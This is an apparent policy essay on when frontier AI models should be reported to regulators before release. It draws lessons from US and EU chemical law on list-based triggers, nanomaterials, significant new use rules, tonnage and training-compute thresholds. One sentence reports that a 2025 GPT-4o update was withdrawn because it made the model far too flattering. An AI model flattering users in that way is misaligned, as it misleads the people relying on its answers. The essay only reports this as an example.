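# When must a new frontier AI model be reported before release? Lessons from chemical regulation

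## What a premarket notice is and what its trigger must decide

A premarket notice is a filing that a company must submit to a regulator before it makes, uses or sells a new product. The regulator may have the power to stop the product or only the right to know about it. Makers of industrial chemicals have filed such notices in the United States since the late 1970s, and drug, pesticide and nuclear companies have similar duties. Since 2023, governments have been trying the same idea with frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

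Every premarket notice requirement depends on a trigger, the rule that determines whether a company must file and by when. The trigger must define what counts as new, which is difficult for a product that its maker keeps revising. Chemical regulators have worked on this problem for fifty years, mainly under two laws. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which governs industrial chemicals. In the European Union, a 2006 regulation called REACH serves the same purpose, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) manages the filings.

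### If the regulator never answers

Legislators use the words notification, registration, approval and licence loosely, so the name of a filing is a poor guide to its legal force. It helps to consider what a company may do if it files everything correctly and the regulator doesn't reply.

Under a pure notification rule, the company waits out a set period and then goes ahead. TSCA worked this way for its first forty years. The old text of its section 5, available on Justia, barred manufacture until a set period had passed and let the EPA extend that period by up to 90 days for good cause. The EPA could even choose whether to review a notice at all, according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021), a summary written for the US Congress. In some cases, such as a significant new use of a known chemical, the EPA had to publish its reasons if the period ended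 before it acted (amendment note, GovInfo), but the product could still go ahead.

Registration also lets a company with a complete file proceed if the regulator does not object. Under REACH, ECHA checks that the dossier contains every required item and that the company has paid the fee, then issues a registration number. The company may start production if ECHA raises no objection within three weeks of submission. ECHA does not have to conclude that the substance is safe. Its *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) assigns that responsibility to industry and describes the regulators' role as spot checks and work on especially problematic areas.

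An approval rule turns silence into a no. TSCA crossed into this territory in 2016, although the filing kept its old name, the premanufacture notice (PMN). Under the current section 5, as printed on GovInfo, a company may make a new chemical only after the EPA has reviewed the notice and made one of three findings:

- The chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The company may begin at once.
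- The EPA has too little information to judge, or the chemical may present such a risk, or people and the environment will meet it in large quantities. The EPA must issue an order, and the company may begin only within its limits.
- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must restrict or prohibit it as far as protection requires.

If the EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay. The EPA must still make its finding, and the missed deadline does not give the company permission to proceed.

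A licence also requires approval, but it governs who may carry on an activity, and the regulator can later revoke it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, give practising medicine and manufacturing drugs as examples. For AI, they propose a national register that developers would have to join before public deployment. It would include no licence or mandatory safety standard for now, because they consider the science of AI safety too immature for enforcement.

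Other AI schemes fall elsewhere on the range. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. It relied on a power to gather information, and no company had to wait for an answer. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, class the order as tracking rather than licensing, which they think would almost certainly need new legislation. At the far end, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting before release. One of its options is a form of approval in which CAISI, the US government body that evaluates AI models, would act as a filter that lets safer models through and catches the rest.

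A trigger for approval needs more care than a trigger for notification. A notification rule that covers too many products takes companies some extra time and paperwork, but an approval rule that does so delays harmless products indefinitely if the agency falls behind.

### The four choices, and a new solvent

Any trigger involves four choices. The first is what it covers, which might be a molecule, a single AI model, a system built from several models, or the company behind them. The second is the test for which of these need a filing, such as absence from a list, tonnes per year, the amount of computation used in training, or a score on a test of dangerous skills. The third is which event the filing must precede, and by how long. The fourth is what to exempt. Bad timing alone can defeat the purpose of a premarket notice. China's algorithm registry, as McKernon and colleagues describe it,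 takes filings within ten days of publication, so it may be a useful record but gives no advance warning.

All four appear in an ordinary chemical case. Suppose a company has developed a solvent for degreasing metal parts and plans to make it in the United States. The EPA's rules are in *Premanufacture Notification* (1983), as currently amended in the eCFR, the online federal code.

TSCA covers a chemical substance "of a particular molecular identity". If the company has only blended two solvents already on the market, it has made a mixture and does not have to file a notice. If it sells the liquid as a pesticide or a drug, other laws apply instead. Here the chemists have made a new molecule by a reaction, so TSCA applies.

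To apply the measure, the company has to find out whether its molecule is on the TSCA Inventory, the official US list of existing chemicals. A covered substance that is not on the list is new, whatever the quantity. The company can't always check this itself, because part of the Inventory is confidential, and the EPA will search that part only for a company that genuinely intends to manufacture the substance. To prove its intention, the company sends a signed statement, the exact chemical identity, an infrared spectrum or similar identifying data, an account of its research so far, the main intended use, the likely factory address and the month it would file a PMN.

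A company must file at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical for commercial purposes, even if it makes only one tank and never sells it. Importing counts as manufacturing. The 90 days start when the EPA receives a complete notice, so filing an incomplete notice early does not let the company start manufacturing sooner.

The chemists could make small amounts for research without filing a notice. The company could also apply for an exemption to test-market a capped quantity with a set number of customers for a fixed period. Yen and Bowers also mention exemptions for some chemicals made in low volumes and for certain polymers. The EPA has 45 days to grant or deny any exemption that requires an application.

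Two details of the solvent case will matter for AI. If the company hires a contractor to make the solvent exclusively for it, and specifies the molecule and controls the total amount and the basic process, then the company, rather than the contractor, must file the notice. An AI reporting rule will likewise have to specify who files when one firm designs a model and trains it in another firm's data centre. The second detail is that the solvent joins the Inventory once production starts, so a rival that makes the same molecule a year later does not have to file. The EPA can still issue a significant new use rule (SNUR), which requires notice before anyone puts a listed chemical to a specified new use.

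### TSCA and REACH in outline

President Ford signed TSCA in 1976. Yen and Bowers trace it to White House advisers who had complained that existing statutes controlled chemicals only as waste or in particular uses such as food and pesticides. Chemicals already in commerce were grandfathered, which meant they were listed on the Inventory and escaped review as new. Any chemical introduced later needs a PMN, and by 2021 the EPA had received more than 40,000 of them. The agency judges whether a chemical poses an "unreasonable risk", a phrase Congress has never defined. In 1991 a federal appeals court interpreted it as requiring the EPA to weigh the cost of any action, and struck down parts of an asbestos rule because the agency had not done so adequately. The 2016 amendments, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, removed cost from the judgment of risk and required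 the EPA to reach a finding on every notice.

REACH grew out of dissatisfaction with the 40 pieces of European legislation it replaced. *REACH: Toward the Safer Management of Chemicals* (2009) calls the reversal of the burden of proof its most distinctive feature, which means public authorities no longer have to prove that a substance is risky before they can act. Each company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it, with more data at higher tonnages. This applies to old substances as well as new ones, and novelty affects only the timing. According to ECHA's guide, new substances had to be registered before manufacture, while pre-registered substances already on the market had deadlines that ran until May 2018. Polymers, waste, medicines and food are among the full or partial exemptions. The European Commission had planned to revise the whole regulation,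 but Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that it would not propose a revision, as reported in the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). A 2026 document from the Council of the EU says the revision will be replaced by simplification through technical committees and stronger enforcement.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

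A developer begins with training. It gathers a huge body of text, code and images and runs an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models of the usual design there is a handy approximation:

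training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 16 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can estimate training compute before the run begins, so a company can predict early whether a rule will cover its model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this predictability is much of the measure's appeal to legislators.

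Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change what it does, for instance to turn a system that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability with little compute. Both techniques make it harder to define a new model by the effort that went into it.

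The developer also tests the model for general ability and for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of performance on such tests at which a duty begins. The developer's own staff may use the model for programming or research, sometimes well before any customer sees it. Release can mean giving access through a website or a programming interface while the model stays on the developer's computers. It can also mean publishing the weights, after which anyone with the hardware can run or fine-tune a copy and the developer cannot recall the copies.

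In practice, developers repeat these steps. A developer may test a model, fine-tune it, use it internally, fine-tune it again and release three versions, so "before release" can refer to several dates.

### Where the comparison with chemicals is weak

Chemical law can apply its duties to a molecule, which has a fixed structure. The solvent that a company makes in ten years will have the structure it described in its notice. AI law has to invent a unit, because what a model's name refers to can change. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models on publication, with sizes spread over three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 McKernon and colleagues had counted at least fifty models under that name.

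This weakness is real but easy to overstate, because many commercial chemicals have no single molecular formula either. Petroleum fractions, for example, are substances of unknown or variable composition (UVCBs), which regulators have had to list by other means. An AI product assembled from several existing models is roughly comparable to a chemical mixture, which TSCA excludes from its new-chemical notices. A similar exclusion may be unwise for AI, because a combination of models may do things that none of its parts can do alone.

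The difference in how chemicals and models are produced seems more serious. Factories make a chemical tonne by tonne, so the amount produced is at least loosely related to how many people and rivers are exposed to it. Regulators can ask for more data as production grows, and can limit harm by stopping production. A developer trains a model once and then copies it at almost no cost. Training compute therefore measures the effort behind the first copy, and is the same whether the model has ten users or a hundred million. The nearest equivalent to tonnage may be the number of users, which is one of the criteria the European Commission can consider under the EU AI Act when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. But nobody knows that number before release, when a premarket notice is due.

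A threshold based on test results can be no more stable than the tests. Toxicologists have standard methods, and the EPA has written test guidelines and laboratory standards into its regulations. REACH specifies which information a registrant must supply at each tonnage. AI evaluators have had much less time to develop standard methods. McKernon and colleagues judged capability tests inadequate as a legal trigger in 2024, and a year later *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still found no rigorous science of AI evaluation.

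The chemical record is useful mainly as evidence about filing rules, including what companies do with exemptions, how agencies behave when notices outnumber reviewers, and what happens to a definition of "new" after people with money at stake have used it for decades. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI models are or how to measure that danger.

### Earlier comparisons and the present positions

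The comparison dates back to at least February 2020, when a blogger, ldodds, proposed it in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* as a thought experiment for uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. ldodds took up the REACH slogan "no data, no market" and was most interested in cost-sharing, since chemical companies that register the same substance share test results to spare animals and money. ldodds admitted that the idea would work best where AI systems need similar data, and that there may be few such cases. McKernon and colleagues later considered REACH alongside the registers for drugs, nuclear devices and dangerous pathogens, and concluded that frontier AI was unusually free of reporting duties. They discuss REACH only briefly, though, and recommend a register without drawing on evidence of how well the chemical ones have performed.

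People who want a reporting trigger for AI disagree about what it should measure. Under a rule modeled on TSCA, a developer would report every model that is not on a list of known ones. Supporters of a quantity threshold would require reporting above a set amount of training compute, much as REACH starts at a tonne; Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools". Others prefer capability thresholds, which resemble the hazard classes that chemical regulators assign to carcinogens and poisons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that a single model is a poor target because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, which is one argument for regulating the developer instead. Opponents of premarket notice doubt that the benefits of any version would justify the burden. These groups also disagree on four practical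 questions: whether a modified model counts as new, what the regulator should do when a notice lacks the data needed to judge it, how many notices an agency can review, and whether the notice is due before training, before internal use or before release.

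## The case for reporting everything that is not on a list

The simplest trigger requires a company to file a notice for any product that is not on a list of known ones. TSCA has used this trigger since 1979, when the EPA began reviewing new chemicals. Its main attraction is that nobody has to decide in advance which products are dangerous. A legislator who sets a trigger by quantity or by hazard is predicting where harm will come from, and if the prediction is wrong, the harmful product goes unreported. Under a list rule, a company files because the regulator hasn't seen the product before, and any argument about risk comes afterwards.

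The rule is also hard to evade, because there is no tonnage or test score for a company to stay just below. In principle, a customer or a rival can check whether a molecule is on the list without seeing the company's sales forecasts. Those forecasts can also be unreliable. In *Chemical Regulation*, Stephenson (2006) told the Senate that companies' estimates of production and use could change substantially after the EPA had finished its review, and that companies mostly had no duty to correct them. Stephenson was speaking for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

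The early record gives the list rule some support. By 2006, the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, but the agency had used TSCA to ban or limit only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA had to prove unreasonable risk in a full rulemaking before it could restrict an existing chemical. Still, supporters of a list would expect roughly this difference, because a regulator can act far more easily before a product has factories and customers.

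### Looking up a molecule

TSCA's version depends on the phrase "particular molecular identity". The definitions in the eCFR don't explain it, but chemists take it to mean which atoms a molecule contains and how they are joined. An ordinary entry on the Inventory gives a standard chemical name and a registry number. If two factories make the same molecule by different processes and sell it under different brands, it is still one substance on the Inventory.

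Taken literally, this would produce an absurd number of filings, because almost any industrial reaction makes substances that nobody wanted. The regulations therefore exclude several kinds:

- **Impurities**, which are present in another substance unintentionally.
- **Byproducts**, if the company has no commercial use for them, or if their only commercial use is as fuel, as waste for disposal or as a source of other substances. Anyone who extracts a substance from a byproduct has to check that substance separately.
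- **Substances formed in use**, for example when glue sets or a match burns.
- **Nonisolated intermediates**, which exist only inside the production equipment and which the company never deliberately removes.
- **Articles**, meaning manufactured objects that work at least partly because of their shape. A company that imports a new substance as part of an article doesn't file for it.

The rule also does not cover mixtures, such as the blended solvent. A combination produced by a chemical reaction still counts as a mixture if the company could have made it without a reaction and every component is already on the list.

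Most of these exclusions apply because the company isn't selling the substance as a chemical in its own right. None requires anyone to show that the substance is harmless. An impurity could be the most toxic substance in a drum and still need no notice of its own, although the EPA can consider impurities when it reviews the main substance, since its instructions ask companies to describe them. So a list rule does involve judgements about what matters, which legislators make when they define the product, before any list exists.

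A company also can't always tell from the public part of the Inventory whether a molecule is listed. If another company has claimed the chemical's identity as a trade secret, the public part shows only an accession number and a generic name that masks the structure. A second company that wants to make the molecule has to send the EPA a bona fide inquiry, with the proof of intent described earlier. If anything is missing, the EPA returns the whole inquiry. Otherwise it searches the confidential part and answers within 30 days. If it finds a match, it also tells the company that originally reported the substance about the inquiry. An importer whose foreign supplier won't disclose the formula has to persuade the supplier to write to the EPA directly.

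A journalist or a worried neighbour can't use this procedure, because they don't intend to manufacture anything. Secrecy was the norm for decades. EPA officials told the GAO that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential, though not always the chemical's identity. In 2016 Congress limited most confidentiality claims to ten years, and the first of these begin to expire in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. The EPA has also been moving chemical names into the public part of the list as it reviews old claims. Still, the public has never been able to check the whole TSCA list.

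### The price of starting with a full list

Congress grandfathered the chemicals already on the market. If it had started with an empty list, every chemical company in the country would have had to file for every product at once. About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when reviews of new ones began in 1979, and they went onto the Inventory without review. By 2006 the Inventory had grown to more than 82,000 chemicals, about three-quarters of which had been there from the start.

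The EPA was supposed to review the old chemicals later, but GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that it had reviewed only about 2 percent of the 62,000. By 2006 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of them. To order a test, the EPA had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was made in large quantities with substantial exposure. Stephenson reported that finalizing a testing rule could take two to ten years. In 1998 the EPA turned to a voluntary programme in which companies would supply basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported at a million pounds or more a year. Companies sponsored most of them, but eight years later more than 200 still had no sponsor.

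The list also went out of date. In 2018 it held over 86,000 chemicals, and the EPA has acknowledged that nobody knew which of them were in commerce. To find out, the EPA had companies report what they had made, imported or processed in the ten years to June 2016, and marked the rest inactive. In August 2025 it counted 86,862 chemicals on the list, of which 42,578 were active. An inactive chemical still counts as existing rather than new, and a company that wants to revive it notifies the EPA, which changes the entry back to active, as EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule* explains.

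Europe made the same choice, and the result was even more lopsided. Its list, the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances, was limited to substances on the market between January 1971 and 18 September 1981. Anything introduced later counted as new, and its maker had to test it and notify the authorities before selling more than small amounts. The European Commission's 2001 white paper, *Strategy for a Future Chemicals Policy*, reported 100,106 existing substances and about 2,700 new ones. After twenty years, the rules for new substances covered less than 1 percent of the market by volume.

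A closed list keeps old and new substances separate, which is an advantage over the American Inventory, where a new chemical looks much like any other entry once it has been added. In Europe, a substance's date permanently determined which rules applied, and a company could avoid the stricter ones by using only substances from before 1981. REACH, the clearest official admission that grandfathering had failed, ended the split by making companies register old and new substances alike.

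The list is only partly to blame for this. The EPA could have reviewed the 62,000 faster with more money and an easier legal test. But a list encourages the problem, because "existing" can suggest that a chemical has been judged safe when it only means that the chemical was on the market by a certain date. Freedhoff (2026), who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, makes a related point in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff* about current proposals to exempt chemicals that closely match listed ones. Freedhoff notes that most Inventory chemicals never had a safety review, so resembling one is little evidence that a new chemical is safe.

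### Nanoscale materials

Grandfathering causes problems at the start, which a legislature can foresee. Nanoscale materials exposed a fault in the definition itself. Their particles measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a human hair is around 80,000 nanometres thick). At that size, a substance can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. It has much more surface area for its mass, so it may be more reactive, and its particles may reach parts of the body that larger ones can't.

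Titanium dioxide is a white pigment that has been on the Inventory from the beginning. If a company grinds or grows it into nanoscale particles, each particle still has the same atoms joined in the same way. In its January 2008 paper *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances*, the EPA said that a nanoscale form with the same molecular identity as a listed substance is the same substance, even though its size may change some of its properties. The company therefore doesn't have to file a premanufacture notice.

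The EPA reached the opposite conclusion about carbon nanotubes. Nanotubes are made of carbon, like graphite, but their atoms are joined in a different arrangement. Later in 2008 the EPA said it generally considered them distinct from graphite and the other forms of carbon on the Inventory, so a nanotube that isn't listed separately needs a notice. Both conclusions follow from the definition, but neither depends on which material is more dangerous, so a toxicologist choosing which nanomaterials to review would be unlikely to use this test.

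The EPA could not easily fix the problem by reading the statute more broadly, since the words "particular molecular identity" are in the Act. It first tried a voluntary reporting programme, which began in 2008. In an interim report a year later, the agency estimated that companies had left out about 90 percent of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market. Congress considered changing the definition. Two bills in 2010 addressed nanoscale materials, and one would have let the EPA distinguish between forms of a substance with the same molecular identity, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies. Neither bill became law.

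In January 2017 the EPA instead issued a reporting rule under a different part of TSCA, which lets it collect information about chemicals already in commerce. Companies had to report the nanoscale forms they had made or processed in the previous three years, along with what they knew about quantities, uses, exposure and health effects. They had to report a new form 135 days before starting to make it, or within 30 days of deciding to make it if they decided less than 135 days ahead. The new form still counted as an existing chemical, so companies had to tell the EPA about it but did not need the agency's approval.

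The rule also had to define when one nanoscale form of a substance differs from another, or companies would have filed for every batch. The EPA's main test required a deliberate change in the process that shifted the average particle size by more than seven times the standard deviation of the measurement, and a shift of the same order in at least one listed property, such as surface reactivity. A change of shape or coating could also create a separate form. Nine years after the first position paper, the agency had kept the list and added a measured threshold for cases where identity was a poor guide.

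### When the use is new and the substance isn't

TSCA has a more general way to require review of a chemical that is already on the list, called a significant new use rule (SNUR). A company that plans a use named in the rule must notify the EPA at least 90 days ahead, and the EPA reviews the notice much as it would review a new chemical. To decide whether a use is significant, the EPA considers factors such as the chemical's likely production volume and whether the use would expose people in a new way or for longer.

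Most SNURs now follow directly from a premanufacture notice. Suppose the EPA reviews the degreasing solvent and allows it on condition that workers wear gloves and the factory releases none of it into rivers. The EPA puts those terms in an order that binds only the company that filed. Once the solvent is on the Inventory, a rival could make it without following them. So the EPA issues a SNUR that defines making or using the solvent without those protections as a significant new use, and every company must then follow the terms or file a notice. The EPA issues these rules in batches. The professional institute IHMM lists a final batch from 29 May 2026 and a proposed one from 10 June that covers chemicals already under such orders.

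For old chemicals, a SNUR can't cover uses that companies are already engaged in when the EPA proposes the rule, because a use has to be new. By 2006, the EPA had issued SNURs for only 173 existing chemicals. Stephenson also found that it had used them for only a small percentage of the new chemicals it reviewed, so companies could put the rest to uses the reviewers had never considered.

Regulation of new chemicals has since become stricter, and industry dislikes the result. In *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler* (2026), Engler says that chemicals that get through review almost always come out with restrictions. Engler, a former EPA chemist who works for Bergeson & Campbell, was testifying for an industry coalition that the firm set up. He argues that customers avoid a restricted chemical even when they already follow every precaution, because a missing record can bring fines of nearly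 $50,000 a day. In one of his examples, the EPA restricted a laundry ingredient over possible harm to aquatic life, although the agency's own worst-case assumptions had shown no risk and the ingredient was the only readily biodegradable one in its class.

Engler has an interest in the outcome, and he doesn't give the EPA's side of that case. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, whether or not the EPA was right about any particular chemical. A buyer compares a new substance that carries conditions with an old one that carries none, perhaps only because nobody has ever reviewed it. Grandfathering therefore favours older products commercially as well as legally, so a list can slow the move to safer products.

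A Senate draft bill of February 2026 would create an alternative called the "stewardship pathway". A manufacturer would assess a chemical's safety in advance, using the EPA's methods, and accept enforceable duties along its supply chain. The EPA would then review only the uses the company intends, according to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”*. A chemical cleared this way would stay off the Inventory and remain legally new, so any other use would still have to be reported to the EPA first.

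At present the EPA has to anticipate the uses that worry it and write a SNUR to hold them back. A chemical on the stewardship pathway would instead be allowed only for its cleared uses. Freedhoff welcomes this feature but doubts the rest of the pathway, because the draft appears to let chemicals onto the market before the EPA has fully reviewed even their intended uses. In *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, Bergeson & Campbell also interprets the pathway as a possible route to market if the EPA doesn't finish its review, and says it sees no other such route in the draft.

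The idea may not get much further soon. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by 24 March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in November's elections. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thinks the outgoing Congress might still renew the EPA's power to charge fees, but probably won't make more substantive changes to TSCA.

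### A register of AI models

For AI, the list would be a public register of models. The rule is more appealing here than in chemistry in one respect. It doesn't require anyone to predict a model's capabilities, and nobody has a theory that predicts them from the model's design.

China comes closest to having such a register. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a list of generative AI services that have completed its filing process. By the end of 2024, 302 services had done so. An app built on a listed model has to display the model's name and filing number so that users can look it up. The EU AI Act also provides for a published list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but that list doesn't trigger the rule, and models are added to it because they meet other criteria.

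A register of AI models needs an equivalent of molecular identity, and the closest is a model's weights. A computer can calculate a hash of any file, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. A developer could register the hash of the weights without revealing anything about how the model works. That would avoid much of the secrecy around the Inventory, where companies often want to hide a substance's identity. Anyone could calculate the hash of a model with published weights and compare it with the register, but if the model stays on the developer's own computers, outsiders would have to trust the developer or an inspector.

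A hash is far too strict a test of identity. Developers often store weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, which changes nearly every number but leaves the model's behaviour much the same. A minor correction changes the hash just as a complete retraining does. But the hash is also not strict enough in one respect, because the same weights can do much more when a developer connects them to a web browser and a programming environment, or gives them longer to work on each problem. This is the same problem as with nanomaterials, whose properties can differ while their identity stays the same.

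Product names have the opposite problem, because one entry could cover many models, such as the fifty or more that went by the name GPT-3. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. The name had not changed, so a register of names would have missed the update. Version numbers are better, but developers decide when to issue them, and having to report each new version would give them a reason to issue fewer.

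The sensible entry probably combines these. The public would see a name, a version, a developer and a registration number, and the regulator would hold the corresponding hashes. The Inventory similarly separates accession numbers from confidential identities. Several sizes of one model could share a filing, much as the EPA lets a company put up to six closely similar chemicals into one notice for a single fee. Someone would still have to decide how much a model may change before it needs a new entry. The 2017 nanomaterials rule suggests that a regulator will end up setting a measured threshold for that, and would do better to set it at the start.

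A list would save less work for AI than it does for chemicals. The Inventory saves more work as it grows, because later makers of a listed molecule don't have to file. But two AI developers never arrive at the same weights independently. Every training run produces a model that isn't on the register, so the list would spare only those who use copies of a registered model. For AI, "report what is not on the list" is therefore very close to "report every new model". Hugging Face, a website where people share models, passed a million of them in September 2024, many of them small variations on others. Without a minimum size or a narrow definition of "model", the regulator would receive far more reports than it could handle. But a minimum size is a threshold, and once the law has one, the threshold rather than the list determines which new models must be reported.

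Exclusions like TSCA's could reduce the number of reports. An app that contains a registered model resembles a manufactured article that contains a listed chemical. The intermediate versions that a developer saves during training and never uses resemble chemicals that stay inside the reactor. But TSCA's exclusions all depend on commercial role, so an AI law that copied them would also ignore danger when determining what to exclude.

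Models released before the law would be easier to handle than the 62,000 chemicals. There are far fewer frontier models, and customers abandon most of them within a few years, whereas companies still make chemicals from the 1970s. Models with published weights are the exception, because people can keep running and modifying them indefinitely. If such a model had a permanent place on the register, developers would have a reason to build new products on it and claim they were existing models.

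The legislature could require developers to list every older model still in use, mark each one as unreviewed, and set a date by which the important ones need a full filing. REACH did this for chemicals after 27 years of the other approach. The EU AI Act of 2024 also sets a date, giving providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. An AI version of the SNUR could cover the gap by requiring notice before anyone uses a listed model for a named purpose, such as running laboratory equipment. This would work reasonably well for a model that customers reach through its developer, who can see and cut off a prohibited use, but once the weights are public, the regulator would first have to find the users.

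## The case for a quantity threshold: tonnes and training compute

A register of AI models needs a minimum model size anyway, and supporters of a quantity threshold would make that minimum the only test for reporting. Companies below the threshold, whether it is set in tonnes or in training compute, would not have to file.

A quantity threshold is practical because a company can calculate in advance how much a factory will produce or how much compute a training run will use. Experts may disagree for years about how dangerous a solvent is, but they can agree on how much of it left the factory. Small producers, who can least afford the paperwork, mostly fall below the threshold without having to ask for an exemption.

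Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a compute threshold because developers know how much compute they will use before they train a model, but often learn what it can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Belfield accepts that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. Only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and each does one or two a year, so the rule would apply to a handful of very rich firms, for which compliance would be a small part of the total cost. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are easy to detect because they need physical infrastructure that uses a great deal of power.

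Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. For chemicals this is a mild problem, because a company that keeps its output under a tonne also limits how much of the substance gets out. It matters much more for AI. If a developer can build an equally capable model while staying below the compute threshold, then training compute is the wrong thing to measure.

### What REACH asks for at each tonnage

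REACH's standard data requirements start at one tonne a year per company, and each higher tonnage band adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Tonnes a year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties and basic tests, such as skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae, and how readily the substance breaks down |
| 10 or more | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a short-term test on fish, and a chemical safety report in which the company assesses the risks |
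| 100 or more | A 90-day animal study, a study of effects on unborn young, and long-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and long-term effects |

Animal studies are expensive, and this arrangement asks for most of them only when a company sells enough to pay for them.

The bands still apply after a substance reaches the market. A company whose output reaches the next band must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs. This reduces the damage from an unreliable forecast, the weakness Stephenson found in the American system.

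Counting by company can leave large quantities of a substance unregistered. If ten importers each bring in 900 kilograms, nine tonnes reach the European market without registration, even if the importers aren't colluding.

### Lighter rules for small amounts

In the United States, whether a chemical must be reported still depends on whether it is on the list, and quantity only affects how much review a new chemical gets. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can apply for a low volume exemption. The EPA then has 30 days for its review instead of 90, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. The chemical isn't added to the Inventory in the ordinary way and stays subject to the conditions of its exemption, so the company must keep to the volume limit.

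This exemption and related ones account for more than half of the new-chemical applications that the EPA receives each year. (The council writes that Congress created the exemption in 2016. In fact the EPA introduced it in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms, and raised the limit to today's figure in 1995.)

The company still has to tell the EPA about the chemical, and the EPA can refuse the exemption. The exemption is also unavailable for two groups of chemicals that may be a serious concern even in small amounts: PFAS, the very durable compounds often called "forever chemicals", and PBTs, which are toxic, last a long time and build up in living things.

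A second American exemption, for chemicals with low release and exposure, has no quantity limit. A company qualifies by showing that almost none of the chemical will reach anyone. Workers must not touch it or breathe it in, which usually means protective equipment or enclosed machinery. Releases must not raise its concentration in rivers and lakes above one part per billion, unless the EPA accepts a higher figure. Exposure is closer than tonnage to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to check because it depends on how the factory handles the chemical every day. An AI version might exempt a very large model that its developer keeps inside a sealed research environment, but an inspector would have similar trouble confirming that the model stayed there.

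South Korea recently raised its threshold for registering new chemicals. The country passed its chemicals law, often called K-REACH, in 2013, after a disinfectant for household humidifiers had caused fatal lung disease. Companies later had to register any new substance from 100 kilograms a year, a tenth of the European threshold. Since 1 January 2025 the threshold has been one tonne a year, and companies below it file a much shorter notification. The government's main reasons were that the old threshold was stricter than those in the EU and other countries, and that testing cost too much for companies that use small amounts of many new substances. In return, the environment ministry took on more checking of the hazard information that comes with the short notifications.

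Those reasons concern cost and trade. They don't show that substances made in amounts between 100 kilograms and a tonne are safe, and no such general finding would be possible. A quantity threshold is always partly a decision about how much paperwork to impose. The Korean government could relax the full requirement and still track these substances because it kept a short filing for amounts below a tonne. REACH requires no registration for those amounts.

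### 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The EU AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* accordingly describes crossing it as sufficient but not necessary for this status.

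The EU also has a lower threshold, much as REACH has lower tonnage bands. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model trained with around 10²³ FLOP or more as a general-purpose model if it can produce text, images or video, and such models carry lighter documentation duties. The European Commission (2025) based that figure on eight widely used models with about a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

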